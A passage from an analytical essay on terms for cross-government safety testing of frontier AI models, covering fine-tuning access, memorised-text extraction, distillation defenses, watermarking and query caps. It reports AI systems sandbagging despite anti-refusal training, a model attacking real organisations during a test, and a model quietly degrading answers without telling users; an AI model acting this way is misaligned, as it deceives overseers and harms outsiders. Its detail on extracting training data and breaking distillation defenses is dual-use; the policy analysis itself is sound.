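| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 16.87 | 0.29 | 23.73 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 11.35 | 0.97 | 20.46 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat, 70B | 0.0 | 1.44 | 0.0 | 3.71 |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 outputs. Before fine-tuning, only about three of GPT-3.5's outputs contained a copied passage, so the 210-fold increase that Nasr and colleagues report is imprecise, but the rise from three outputs to more than 230 is far too large to be due to chance. The choice of fine-tuning examples made a big difference, since a different set of 1,000 examples raised GPT-3.5's rate to only 4.3%.

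The researchers chose their examples to undo the models' chat training, so a team fine-tuning a model for hacking would probably make it recite much less training data. The researchers could also recover specific documents. When they gave the adapted GPT-3.5 the openings of book excerpts and toxic web pages that OpenAI might have trained on, it continued 4% of them word for word for at least 50 tokens.

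Liu and colleagues extracted longer passages from newer models. The longest passage from any of their three models exceeded 460 words after fine-tuning on other books, compared with 26 from the unmodified GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on copyrighted ones, so a developer could not prevent the extraction by screening the examples for copyrighted text.

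Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the headline claim that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, because the method counts matches as short as five words. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports the objection. In the largest set of experiments, matches covered 48.5% of the average book, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or about 3% of the average book, were in passages of 50 words or more. Such passages made up much more of a few books, including 69% of *Coraline* for GPT-4o.

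These experiments also needed a lot of output. Cooper estimates that querying the adapted copies of GPT-4o cost about $11,500, while fine-tuning added only about $300. Those queries produced roughly 810 million tokens, about four times the generous estimate for the whole hospital test. Capping the number of queries to an adapted copy would therefore restrict this kind of extraction far more than charging more for fine-tuning.

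A filter outside the model can help too, because fine-tuning does not alter it. Google's filter often blocked text it recognised from a book, even after Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could keep a similar filter on a fine-tuned copy of its model and set it to block the developer's licensed and expert-written material as well.

### What the training statistics disclose

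Hosted services commonly report the training loss averaged over the tokens, the same measure engineers use when they distil a model from a teacher's text. A tester can convert an average loss, L, into a typical probability for the right token, e^(−L). A loss of 0.5 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.61, and a loss of 3 means about 0.05.

The statistics reported during fine-tuning can reveal some of what a developer withholds when its API returns only text. If a tester submitted a document as a training example, the first reported loss would indicate how well the model could already predict it. Many methods for testing whether a developer trained on a document start from that loss, but they do little better than chance in fair comparisons.

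The statistics also carry very little information about the weights. A job that reported two 32-bit numbers at each of 1,000 steps would return 64,000 bits, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits. The larger risk is that a tester might run many small jobs to measure the probabilities of chosen words. The developer can prevent most of this by limiting the number of jobs and reporting one rounded average for each. It could even report only that training has finished, because the tester can judge the fine-tuned copy by querying it.

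### Three ways to arrange it

A developer can let the tester fine-tune the model, do the fine-tuning itself to the tester's specification, or supply a version it has already trained not to refuse.

| Arrangement | What the developer exposes | What the tester exposes | What the tester must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester fine-tunes directly | Answers without refusals, more memorised text and training statistics | Its training examples and test tasks | That the service trained the right model on all the examples |
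| The developer fine-tunes and returns results | Scores, and any answers it chooses to show | Its specification and test tasks | That the developer trained the model well, tested it properly and reported everything |
| The developer supplies a non-refusing version | Dangerous answers to the test tasks | Its test tasks | That the version has all the abilities of the original |

**Direct fine-tuning** gives the tester the most control. The tester can try different examples until an ability appears, or until it is satisfied that none will produce it. But the tester also learns which examples best remove a model's safeguards, and could use them on any open-weight model. Charnock and colleagues warn that if such datasets and methods leaked, they could help people misuse models. A rival government would also have reservations, because the developer could read every example it uploaded.

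**Fine-tuning by the developer** can expose very little if the developer gives the testers only scores. It may also give a more accurate upper limit on the model's capabilities, because the developer knows its model and can use training methods that it does not offer to outsiders. The gpt-oss tests are a partial precedent. OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself, then ran four further tests on the result with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It did not publish the fine-tuned weights.

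The weakness is that a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find little danger in it. The tester could check some of the developer's results by querying the adapted copy. Suppose the developer reports that the copy solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks, the tester reruns ten of the 40 reported failures, chosen at random, and the copy performs the same way each time. If the copy had really solved 20 of those 40, the chance that all ten reruns would fail is about 1 in 4,600. If it had solved only four, the chance would be about 30%. The reruns would reveal the copy's answers to only ten tasks, but they could not show whether the developer had trained the copy badly.

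**A non-refusing version** of the model is the simplest to provide, and developers often have one already for their own tests. Charnock and colleagues class it as black-box access, like ordinary queries, and put custom fine-tuning one level higher, alongside access to token probabilities. The tester receives no training statistics and cannot train the model to recite text. It would probably recite less than Nasr and colleagues' adapted copies, which had stopped behaving like chat assistants, but they did not test a non-refusing version.

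A version trained not to refuse may still hide an ability. Taylor and colleagues found that anti-refusal training did not remove sandbagging, and they warn that it could cause sandbagging if a model learns to give poor answers instead of refusing. The tester can compare the version with the public model on harmless tasks, but this check would miss a model that underperforms only on dangerous ones.

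In the hospital test, the Chinese team could first run its 100 hacking tasks on the American model with the safeguards on. If the model refused only a few, fine-tuning would add little. If it refused many, the developer could supply a non-refusing version, and fine-tune a copy only for tasks that this version unexpectedly failed. For that fine-tuning, the team would have to provide at least one worked solution to a similar task, which would show the developer some of what the team knew about attacks. The developer could return scores and allow a few reruns.

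The case for direct fine-tuning is stronger if a Chinese developer asks American testers to examine a model before publishing its weights. The testers would learn how to remove the model's safeguards slightly earlier than everyone else, and the developer could still decide not to publish.

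## Setting limits on queries and outputs, and what they cost the test

Whether or not the tester may fine-tune the model, the two sides must agree on which outputs the tester receives, how many, and what it may keep. Every limit reduces what the tester can measure, sometimes only slightly and sometimes so much that the test would hardly be worth running.

### Withholding or rounding token probabilities

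Withholding probabilities mainly protects the model's design. As providers restricted what their APIs returned, the cost of measuring a model's hidden dimension rose from under $1,000 to roughly $400,000. A rival that wants to distil the model also has to train on text alone.

These limits slow the tester more than they reduce what it can learn. However, it can no longer measure rare behaviour without many queries, or use the output probabilities to confirm that the model on sale is the one it tested.

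Rounding is a compromise, and how much it hides from the tester depends on how the developer rounds. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of beginning its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure". If the developer rounds probabilities to the nearest percentage point, the tester sees zero. If the developer rounds the natural logarithm to one decimal place, the tester sees −6.9 and can recover the probability to within about 5%. There are only 201 such values between 0 and −20, so each carries at most 7.7 bits, less than half of what one token of text can carry. A developer could safely return that number for a word the tester had named in advance. Letting the tester choose new words with every query would be riskier, because the tester could combine many rounded values to study the output layer.

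### Summarising the reasoning or showing it on site

Another model gains less ability from training on summaries than on full reasoning traces, and summaries can leave out passwords or memorised text that appears in a full trace. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, describes how Anthropic measured the effect on ability. Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning traces and has a smaller model shorten the remarks that an agent makes between commands. Its researchers fine-tuned other models on transcripts of real use and measured their gains. The summaries clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the protection "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it.

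The protection looks weaker if the rival keeps training its student. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had a weak model expand summaries into approximate reasoning traces. Students trained on these did worse at first than students trained on the real traces, but the gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The results were similar when the teacher was Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. Javaheri and colleagues explain that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve occasionally, for which approximate traces are good enough, and reinforcement learning then makes the student solve them reliably.

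This qualifies the earlier finding that rebuilt traces gave a student about half the benefit of real ones, because that experiment stopped after distillation. However, the students Javaheri and colleagues trained through both stages had at most 3 billion weights and learned only mathematics. A summary of a long hacking run may leave out more of what a student needs than a summary of mathematical reasoning does.

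Rivals may also be able to extract the full traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese laboratory that sent more than 12,000 trial requests, each with a different method for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful methods in a larger campaign. A developer could spot such a search more easily in a single tester's account than across thousands of fake accounts.

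Summaries weaken the test mainly because the tester can no longer judge whether a monitor reading the full reasoning would have caught a misbehaving agent. A summary might also drop the one sentence that explains an action, such as the one in which Mythos 5 mistakenly concluded that its targets were simulated. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi accepts this loss of visibility as a tradeoff for preventing distillation.

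Alternatively, the developer can show testers the full traces in a room on its own premises and let them leave with only their notes. Someone writing by hand at 20 words a minute would copy fewer than 10,000 words in an eight-hour day. But one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 10,000 hours to read the 200 million tokens assumed for the hospital test, so the testers would have to read a sample or search the traces with software that the developer allowed into the room. They also couldn't show a puzzling trace to an outside expert or look at it again months later.

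### Capping the number of queries

A cap reduces all three losses, but it is weakest against the transfer of an ability that the student model nearly has, because 1,000 well-chosen examples raised one student's mathematics score by 23 points. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. The hospital test's 2,000 runs would fall below that number, and far below the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba between May and July 2026.

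Even so, 10,000 is not a safe limit. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help someone achieve dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic describes these results only in general terms, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If the effect is substantial, a developer can't assume that a test on harmless subjects transfers only harmless skills.

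Caps make it harder for a tester to show that a model cannot do something. If a model fails a task in all n attempts, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

Twenty failures in a row are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 14%. A criminal whose model succeeded 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. After 100 failures in a row, the upper limit is 3%.

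The agreement should cap tasks and repeats separately, because more tasks show how broad an ability is and more repeats show how reliable it is. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for people trying to copy a model, noting that good new questions are expensive to produce, whereas repeating an old one adds only the cost of the query.

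Blocking a subject altogether has worked against at least one company trying to copy a model's skills. According to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards degraded the results. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. But blocking a subject would also prevent testers from measuring what a model could do there without its safeguards.

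### Returning scores from a sealed test

If the developer runs the tester's questions and returns only scores, the tester receives almost nothing it could copy. Passes and failures for 2,000 runs amount to 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. The developer could also report partial progress at little risk. If each hacking task had ten milestones, such as finding the right machine or obtaining a password, reporting how many the model reached in every run would take less than a kilobyte. The tester could then distinguish a model that almost succeeded from one that made no progress.

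A tester that sees only scores cannot notice anything it did not plan to measure. In the July test of Mythos 5, a table of captured flags would not have shown that the model had attacked real organisations. The tester also has to trust the developer to grade accurately and to try hard to get the model's best performance. Rerunning a random sample of failures, as described for fine-tuned copies, can catch false reports but not a lack of effort.

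The tester could take part directly in a sealed computing environment, where the model and the test run on computers with no internet connection and only agreed results leave. This could also protect the tester's secret questions, and it would prevent an agent from attacking outsiders. But the model could not use live websites or download tools as a real attacker would, so its score might be too low. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access for that reason.

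How well the environment protects the outputs depends on what is allowed to leave it. A 50-page report could hold 25,000 words, enough to include several worked attacks, so the developer would want to read the report before it leaves. The tester would then need a guarantee that the developer could remove technical details but not unwelcome findings. Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. If the weights went to computers in the rival's building, a flaw in the seal could give the rival the whole model. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers avoids this, but the tester then needs a way to confirm that the developer has not swapped the model or read the tester's questions.

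### Deleting the outputs afterwards

A promise to delete outputs is meant to limit copying after the test, but deleting them does not affect a model already trained on them. Fine-tuning can take less than an hour, so a 30-day deadline would leave plenty of time for it. The promise is more useful against accidental leaks and against methods not yet invented, such as better ways to recover weights from stored probabilities.

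A neutral third party could hold an encrypted copy of the transcripts that opens only with keys from both sides, so that the tester can still defend its findings after deletion. The tester could also keep a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the text. The hash would let it prove that a disputed transcript was the original without keeping a readable copy.

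### Altering outputs so that they teach badly

A developer can also change the wording of the model's answers so that a student model trained on them learns poorly, while a human reader still gets a useful answer. In February, Anthropic said it was developing such safeguards without making its service worse for legitimate customers. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended the same tactic against suspected distillers.

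The best-known method, from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), changes how software picks each token, favouring those that would worsen the performance of a "student" model trained on the outputs. The developer can't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small open model, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

1. The developer measures the proxy's loss on a set of problems and calculates g, the direction of change in the proxy's weights that would raise the loss fastest.
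2. It saves a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved by a small amount, ε times g. This copy is slightly worse at the problems.
3. Before the teacher writes a token, both copies process the same text and give a probability for every possible next token.
4. For each token i, a program compares the two:

Δ_i = [ln p_worse(i) − ln p_proxy(i)] / ε

5. Software picks the next token with a probability proportional to

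exp(ln p_teacher(i) / T + λ Δ_i),

where T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the alteration.

When Δ_i is positive, the worse copy gives the token a higher probability than the ordinary copy, so training a student on that token would tend to make the student worse at the problems. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, "lock", "door" and "key" had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If λΔ is 1 for "door" and 0 for the others, the probabilities become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the teacher writes "door" about twice as often.

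Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights, and the alteration worked even though the proxy was a Qwen model and the student was from a different family, Llama. The teacher still answered about 70% of mathematics problems correctly, while training on its traces made the student worse. Raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its choices more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%.

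Two later teams tested whether the damage lasts.

| Experiment | Loss of teacher performance | Effect on the student | What happened when the copier did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libon and colleagues | About 20% | About a 40% loss of accuracy | Cleaning up the traces and doubling the queries removed most of the loss at weaker settings |
| Javaheri and colleagues, low | 10% | Worse after distillation | Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap |
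| Javaheri and colleagues, mild | 30% | Worse after distillation | Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap |
| Javaheri and colleagues, high | 86% | Much worse after distillation | The gap remained |

Libon and colleagues also found that one extra input feature, which some companies' APIs offer, restored nearly all the student's accuracy at every setting that left the teacher reasonably useful. They add that altered outputs contain more mistakes, so honest users have to ask again, and a query cap high enough for them also gives a copier enough attempts to find good answers. Safety testers repeat each task whether or not the outputs are altered.

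At the strongest setting that Javaheri and colleagues tried, the student did badly because its teacher had become very bad. They think even a 10% loss of performance is probably too much for a commercial product. Their teacher had only 1.5 billion weights, so the trade-off could be better in large models, but they give a general reason to doubt this, which is that an answer containing the information an honest reader needs also contains most of what a copier needs.

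Other methods edit a trace after the model has written it. The rewriting method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to about 10%, close to random guessing. Swapping only 30 tokens in a trace had much less effect. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* concentrates the changes in a few influential parts of the trace, so a copier is less likely to notice them.

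The teacher's accuracy doesn't reflect all the harm to its output. In one example from Savani and colleagues, at a setting where the teacher scored 71%, the trace contained strings of unrelated words and a claim that the model was not designed to help with sales calculations, but the model then solved the sales problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore calls for measuring how fluent and usable the traces are as well as whether the answers are right.

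### Why altered outputs spoil an honest test

Altering a model's outputs changes what the tester measures, and the effect can be much larger on a long task than on a single question. Suppose the alteration gives each step of a 50-step attack an extra 1% chance of failure. The overall success rate falls by about 40%, because 0.99^50 is about 0.61. A model that breaks into the simulated hospital in half of its runs would then appear to succeed in only about 30%. The published trade-offs come mostly from mathematics problems, so they do not show how much the success rate of long attacks would fall.

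Altered reasoning can mislead testers in other ways. A program that counts refusals might have counted the false refusal in the sales example. Testers checking whether a monitor could follow an agent's reasoning would be judging text that the developer had deliberately damaged.

Telling the tester about the alteration helps only partly, because the tester still doesn't know what the original model would have scored. Keeping it secret is worse, because a developer that wants to release its model benefits from a low score on a dangerous task and could innocently attribute one to protection against copying. The rival might also discover the alteration. The American agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures, and a government team that did the same could come to distrust the whole test.

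Anthropic's customers reacted this way in June 2026, when the company released Fable 5 and disclosed in its technical documentation that the model would quietly become less effective on requests about building leading language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) describes safety researchers who hesitated to use the model because they couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the limit. The essay also gives a reason for the secrecy: attackers can learn from a visible warning which attempts have failed. Anthropic apologised within days and made the limits visible, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. It had planned from the start to switch openly to a weaker model for requests that looked like distillation.

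A developer may also have older countermeasures running. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which showed that the API could silently add descriptions of invented tools to the model's hidden instructions. In a hacking test, an agent might waste steps trying to use these tools.

The testing agreement should therefore require the developer to switch off all hidden alterations for the tester's account and to tell the tester whenever a filter intervenes. The tester would struggle to check compliance from scores alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 50% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,560 runs from its own account and as many from a copy of the model that it knew to be unaltered, which is more runs than in the whole hospital test.

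The developer could separate the measurement from the transcripts by letting the tester score the unaltered outputs in a sealed environment and take home only altered ones. The scores would then apply to the real model. But the tester could not use the altered transcripts as exact evidence, and a rival that used reinforcement learning might still get most of their value for training.

### Watermarks that survive in a student

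A developer can mark its outputs so that it can later tell whether someone trained a student model on them, rather than trying to stop the student from learning. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which tokens count as "green" at each position. Software slightly raises the logits of the green tokens, so the finished text contains more of them than chance would produce, but a reader without the key doesn't notice.

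A student trained on this text picks up some of the preference for green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) calls this trace "radioactivity" and concludes that it can show with high confidence that a model was fine-tuned on marked text. To look for it, the developer feeds marked text to the suspect model and records the model's most likely token at each position. The score is the proportion of these tokens that are green.

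Suppose half the vocabulary is green at every position. Over 10,000 separate positions, an innocent model should predict about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. It would reach 5,213 only about once in 100,000 tests. With a million positions, a green share of 50.2% would be about as unlikely, so a large sample can reveal a faint trace. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024), a survey, gives one in 100,000 or one in a million as example thresholds for strong evidence.

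These thresholds set the rate of false accusations only if the developer applies the watermark correctly. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that the calculation holds when software adds a preference for green tokens one token at a time. If the developer writes several versions of a passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens, an innocent model that writes in a similar style will also favour green tokens. A suspect model may also repeat green phrases from the text it has just read, so the test has to exclude those repeats.

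The threshold does not determine how often the test misses a guilty model. According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), that depends on the strength of the watermark, the share of marked text in the training data, the size of the student and the method of fine-tuning. Three of the likely conditions in a hacking test would make detection harder:

- The marked text may be a small share of the training data. The hospital test's 2,000 runs would make up only 2% of a set of 100,000.
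- Commands and code leave the model little choice of words. If it gives the correct next token a probability of 99.9%, raising every other logit by 1 reduces that only to 99.7%, so the text carries almost no mark.
- Rewriting the text can remove the pattern, and Z.AI allegedly had Claude clean up the reasoning traces it collected before training on them.

The developer can strengthen the watermark by raising the green logits further, but this changes the model's behaviour more. A watermark alters outputs too, so the tester should know about it and compare a sample of marked and unmarked runs. Watermarking does less damage than antidistillation sampling at the same strength, because a secret key determines the favoured tokens regardless of the harm they do.

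Access to the suspect model's weights makes the trace easier to detect, so an American developer could examine an open-weight Chinese model more thoroughly than a Chinese developer could examine a closed American one.

### Testing a model's origin without a watermark

Without a watermark, the developer can check whether the suspect model gives the test's outputs an unusually high probability. Sander and colleagues found this difficult in the most realistic conditions. The methods described earlier for detecting training documents have the same weakness. They miss most documents even in fine-tuning data, where they work best.

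Li's comparison of wrong answers to obscure questions would probably miss a student model fine-tuned on a few thousand hacking runs, because the student would keep nearly all its earlier factual errors. Similar style is even weaker evidence, because many models have trained on public text written by ChatGPT or Claude, and a suspect model could have picked up that style without anyone querying either one to copy it.

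Unlike an outsider, the developer can plan the comparison before the test. Suppose it runs each of 1,000 tasks twice, lets a coin toss decide which transcript the tester receives, and keeps the other secret. If nobody trained the suspect model on the tester's transcripts, the model should assign the higher probability to the delivered transcript in about 500 of the pairs. Chance alone would produce 568 or more such pairs only about once in 100,000 tests. The coin toss makes this error rate reliable because it removes any systematic difference in subject, style or date between the two sets. The method leaves the outputs unaltered, but it requires the suspect model's probabilities and could fail if the rival had rewritten the transcripts.

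### What such a test could prove to a government

A positive result would be better evidence than what the US agencies published in September, because a third party could repeat the calculation. It would show that someone had trained the model on particular text, but not who had passed the text on or whether Beijing had approved. If the developer used the same watermark key for every account, the text could equally have come from a reseller. A separate key for the tester would narrow the source to the tester's account, although a thief or a careless employee on either side could still have leaked the outputs.

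The accused government would ask how the developer chose its key, because at a threshold of one in 100,000, a dishonest accuser could try 100,000 random keys against an innocent model and expect about one to incriminate it. To rule this out, the developer could deposit a hash of the key, or of its list of coin tosses, with a neutral body before the test. To prove its case, it would then have to reveal the key to that body. If the key became public, anyone could find the green tokens and edit them out of text that was still in use.

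A negative result would prove very little, since the trace could escape detection if marked text made up only a small share of the training data or had been thoroughly rewritten. The tests also require access to the model, which an American developer would not have if Chinese researchers trained a military model on the outputs and kept it on their own computers.

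## Working through the terms of a four-week test

An agreement would combine several of these limits, and their effects are easier to judge in a single case. The following test is invented. It extends the hospital test with questions on other dangerous subjects, and makes these assumptions:

- A Chinese government team tests an American model for four weeks. Its five members each work 20 eight-hour days.
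- The team asks 5,000 questions ten times each. The model writes 4,000 tokens per answer, including its reasoning.
- The team also sets 100 hacking tasks and has the model attempt each one 20 times. In each of these 2,000 runs, the model takes 200 steps and writes 100,000 tokens.
- The model has a trillion weights and a hidden dimension of 8,192.
- The developer switches off the safeguards outside the model but leaves its trained refusals in place. It allows no fine-tuning.
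- Anything the team takes home reaches Chinese AI companies.

The model writes 50,000 answers to the questions, totaling 200 million tokens, and 2,000 runs, totaling another 200 million. Together, that makes 52,000 outputs and 400 million tokens.

### Whether the sizes are realistic

The number of runs is plausible. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on work such as coding and web browsing, using 21,730 agent runs, or about 2,400 per model. The runs averaged about 115,000 tokens each.

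Several published tests offer a closer comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard scores agents on command-line work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's capture-the-flag exercises. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers two hacking benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

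| Test | Tasks or questions | Attempts at each | Limit on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5 | Not given |
| AISI capture-the-flag | 71 | 5 | 50 million tokens, read and written |
| CAISI, CTF-Archive | 285 | Not given | 1 million weighted tokens |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 41 | Not given | 300 messages |
| The Last Ones | 1 | 10 | 100 million tokens, read and written |
| Invented test, hacking | 100 | 20 | 100,000 tokens written |
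| Invented test, questions | 5,000 | 10 | 4,000 tokens written |

The invented test has more questions than a government team would probably use. The benchmarks whose sizes CAISI gives contain a total of 988 tasks and questions. The test also uses ten attempts at each question instead of the usual five, because repeated failures then put a lower ceiling on the model's success rate. Five failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%, and ten with a rate of up to 26%.

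The length of a run is harder to check because evaluators count tokens differently. The invented test counts only what the model writes. AISI's limits also count what the model reads, and an agent rereads its whole record at every step. Suppose the computer's replies are as long as the model's messages, so that the record grows by 1,000 tokens a step. Over 200 steps the model writes 100,000 tokens but reads

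1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 19.9 million.

CAISI's weighted total counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and all input at 2%. By that measure, the invented run uses about 520,000 tokens, roughly half of CAISI's budget for a capture-the-flag task.

For the hardest tasks, 100,000 written tokens is too few. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

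McFadyen and colleagues had agents summarise their record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent that did this could write just under 400,000 tokens within a 50-million limit. If the Chinese team allowed that much for its ten hardest tasks, the invented test's total would rise from 400 million written tokens to about 460 million. The change is small, so the calculations below use the original figure.

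A developer should therefore cap the tokens a model writes rather than the total it reads and writes. The ten attempts at The Last Ones were limited to a billion tokens combined, more than twice the size of the invented test. By the same arithmetic, the model could have written fewer than 8 million of those tokens. A tight limit on the total would keep the tester from seeing some of the model's abilities but do little to reduce what the tester could copy.

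### How the totals compare with distillation

The 52,000 answers and runs equal about a third of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, 1.5% of Moonshot's and 0.4% of MiniMax's. This counts each run as one exchange. If each of a run's 200 steps counts separately, the test produces 450,000 exchanges, which is three times DeepSeek's alleged total, 13% of Moonshot's and 3.5% of MiniMax's.

The test also produces 52,000 examples, while Muennighoff and colleagues trained their student model on 1,000. But they selected those from about 59,000, so a rival would start with a pool nearly as large, though with far fewer distinct questions. Repeated answers to the same question would still be useful. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trained a model to reason about images and text, using eight verified answers per question instead of one raised the student's average score from 50.5 to 55.2.

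By current standards, 2,000 agent runs is a small dataset. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000. But a small set can improve even a fairly strong student. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 3,000 successful runs by a larger Qwen model, some of them repeated, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 47.9% to 53.6%. This is a reason to expect somewhat more from the hospital runs than the earlier experiments with weaker students suggested. However, those 3,000 runs came from a collection covering 500 pieces of scientific work, and the hospital runs cover only 100 tasks.

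A rival might do as well with runs from its own models. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* compared student models, each trained on 1,700 error-free runs from a different teacher model. The student trained on Claude Opus 4.6's runs scored 10.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the one trained on runs from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much weaker agent, scored 19.1%. DeepSeek's model checked files and results more often as it worked, and its student learned to do the same.

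This is reassuring about general skill but less so about dangerous skills, because the comparison used only tasks that all the teachers could solve. If only the American model can solve a task, the rival has no successful runs of its own to train on.

These experiments suggest that a full export might improve a mid-sized Chinese model by a few percentage points on general command-line work. The gain could be larger on tasks like those in the test, and would probably be smaller for China's best models.

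### Why a query cap cannot hide the hidden dimension

If the developer returned full logits, no useful cap on queries would protect the hidden dimension. The model produces a list of logits for every token it writes, and testers can work out the dimension once the number of lists exceeds it. Three answers of 4,000 tokens each supply 12,000 lists, which is more than a dimension of 8,192. The developer would have to stop the test after two such answers to prevent this.

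Returning logits only for the first token of each reply would not help much either. Repeating a question gives the same list of logits for that token, so the 5,000 questions would supply only 5,000 different lists, but the hacking runs would supply another 400,000, one for each step. All three sets of terms below therefore exclude logits and probabilities.

### Three sets of terms

This table gives the likely losses before any allowance for what customers can already buy.

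| | Scores only | Text read on site, reasoning summarised | Full export with reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied ability | Almost none | Individual techniques, and at most about 13 runs copied by hand | Up to 52,000 training examples |
| Revealed design | A rough size, if the questions test obscure facts | The same | The same, plus text that could carry at most 0.04% of the information in the weights |
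| Leaked training data | Whether the model can recite a chosen passage, if the scoring checks for it | Passages that a reader notices and copies | Perhaps 80,000 tokens of web text, and any expert-written solutions the model repeats |
| Safety questions answered | How often does the model succeed or refuse? | Also, did it really solve the task, and did it do anything outside it? | Also, could a monitor have caught it, and do outside experts agree? |

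Under the first set of terms, the developer runs everything and returns 52,000 pass-or-fail results, which fit in 6.5 kilobytes. The developer could add the success rate at several token limits to show the team whether the model was still improving when the test stopped. How much the results reveal about the model depends on what the team asks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a model's size from scores on factual questions alone, so the developer should check the questions and scoring rules for anything unrelated to safety.

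Scores can lead the team to overestimate or underestimate what the model can do. When CAISI reviewed transcripts from a set of 40 hacking exercises, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had used an answer or walkthrough from the internet. A score alone would count these as successful hacks. Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite problem on three benchmarks, where the agent had met an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. They also point out that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details.

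Reading the text on site would reveal most of these problems. At 250 words a minute, five people working full time for four weeks would read 12 million words, or about 4% of the test's output. To choose what to read, they could follow Kapoor and colleagues, who had a language model search 1,634 transcripts for specific kinds of behaviour, then checked by hand a sample of what it flagged. The developer could run a similar search on its own computers, using the team's instructions.

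The readers could not take much training data home. If all five did nothing but copy text at 20 words a minute, they would leave with 960,000 words, equivalent to about 13 hacking runs. The limit fails if the team's own computers carry out the model's commands, because those computers would record every command. The software that carries them out therefore has to stay on site too. The limit also does little to protect a single clever idea, because an expert who reads about a new way to break into a hospital network can remember it without copying anything.

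Exporting everything would let the team study the full reasoning at home and consult outside experts, but a rival could then train on all of it.

Reasoning traces make the export much more valuable for training. Guha and colleagues trained one student model on 12,000 full traces and another on the same traces with the self-reflection removed, which cut their average length from about 11,600 tokens to 330. The first student scored 84.0% on MATH500 and the second 61.8%, below the 70.8% they report for the model before training. Removing self-reflection is cruder than writing a summary, and a rival could rebuild some of the missing reasoning. Even so, a developer could withhold much of the transcripts' training value by exporting only the answers and commands.

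### Public and unreleased models

If the model is already on sale, a rival can buy most of the text. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, 400 million tokens would cost $20,000, plus the cost of input tokens. The 2,000 hacking runs would probably also cost about $20,000, based on AISI's average of about $10 per run at its 50-million-token limit. Chinese companies would have to buy through resellers, as they allegedly do already.

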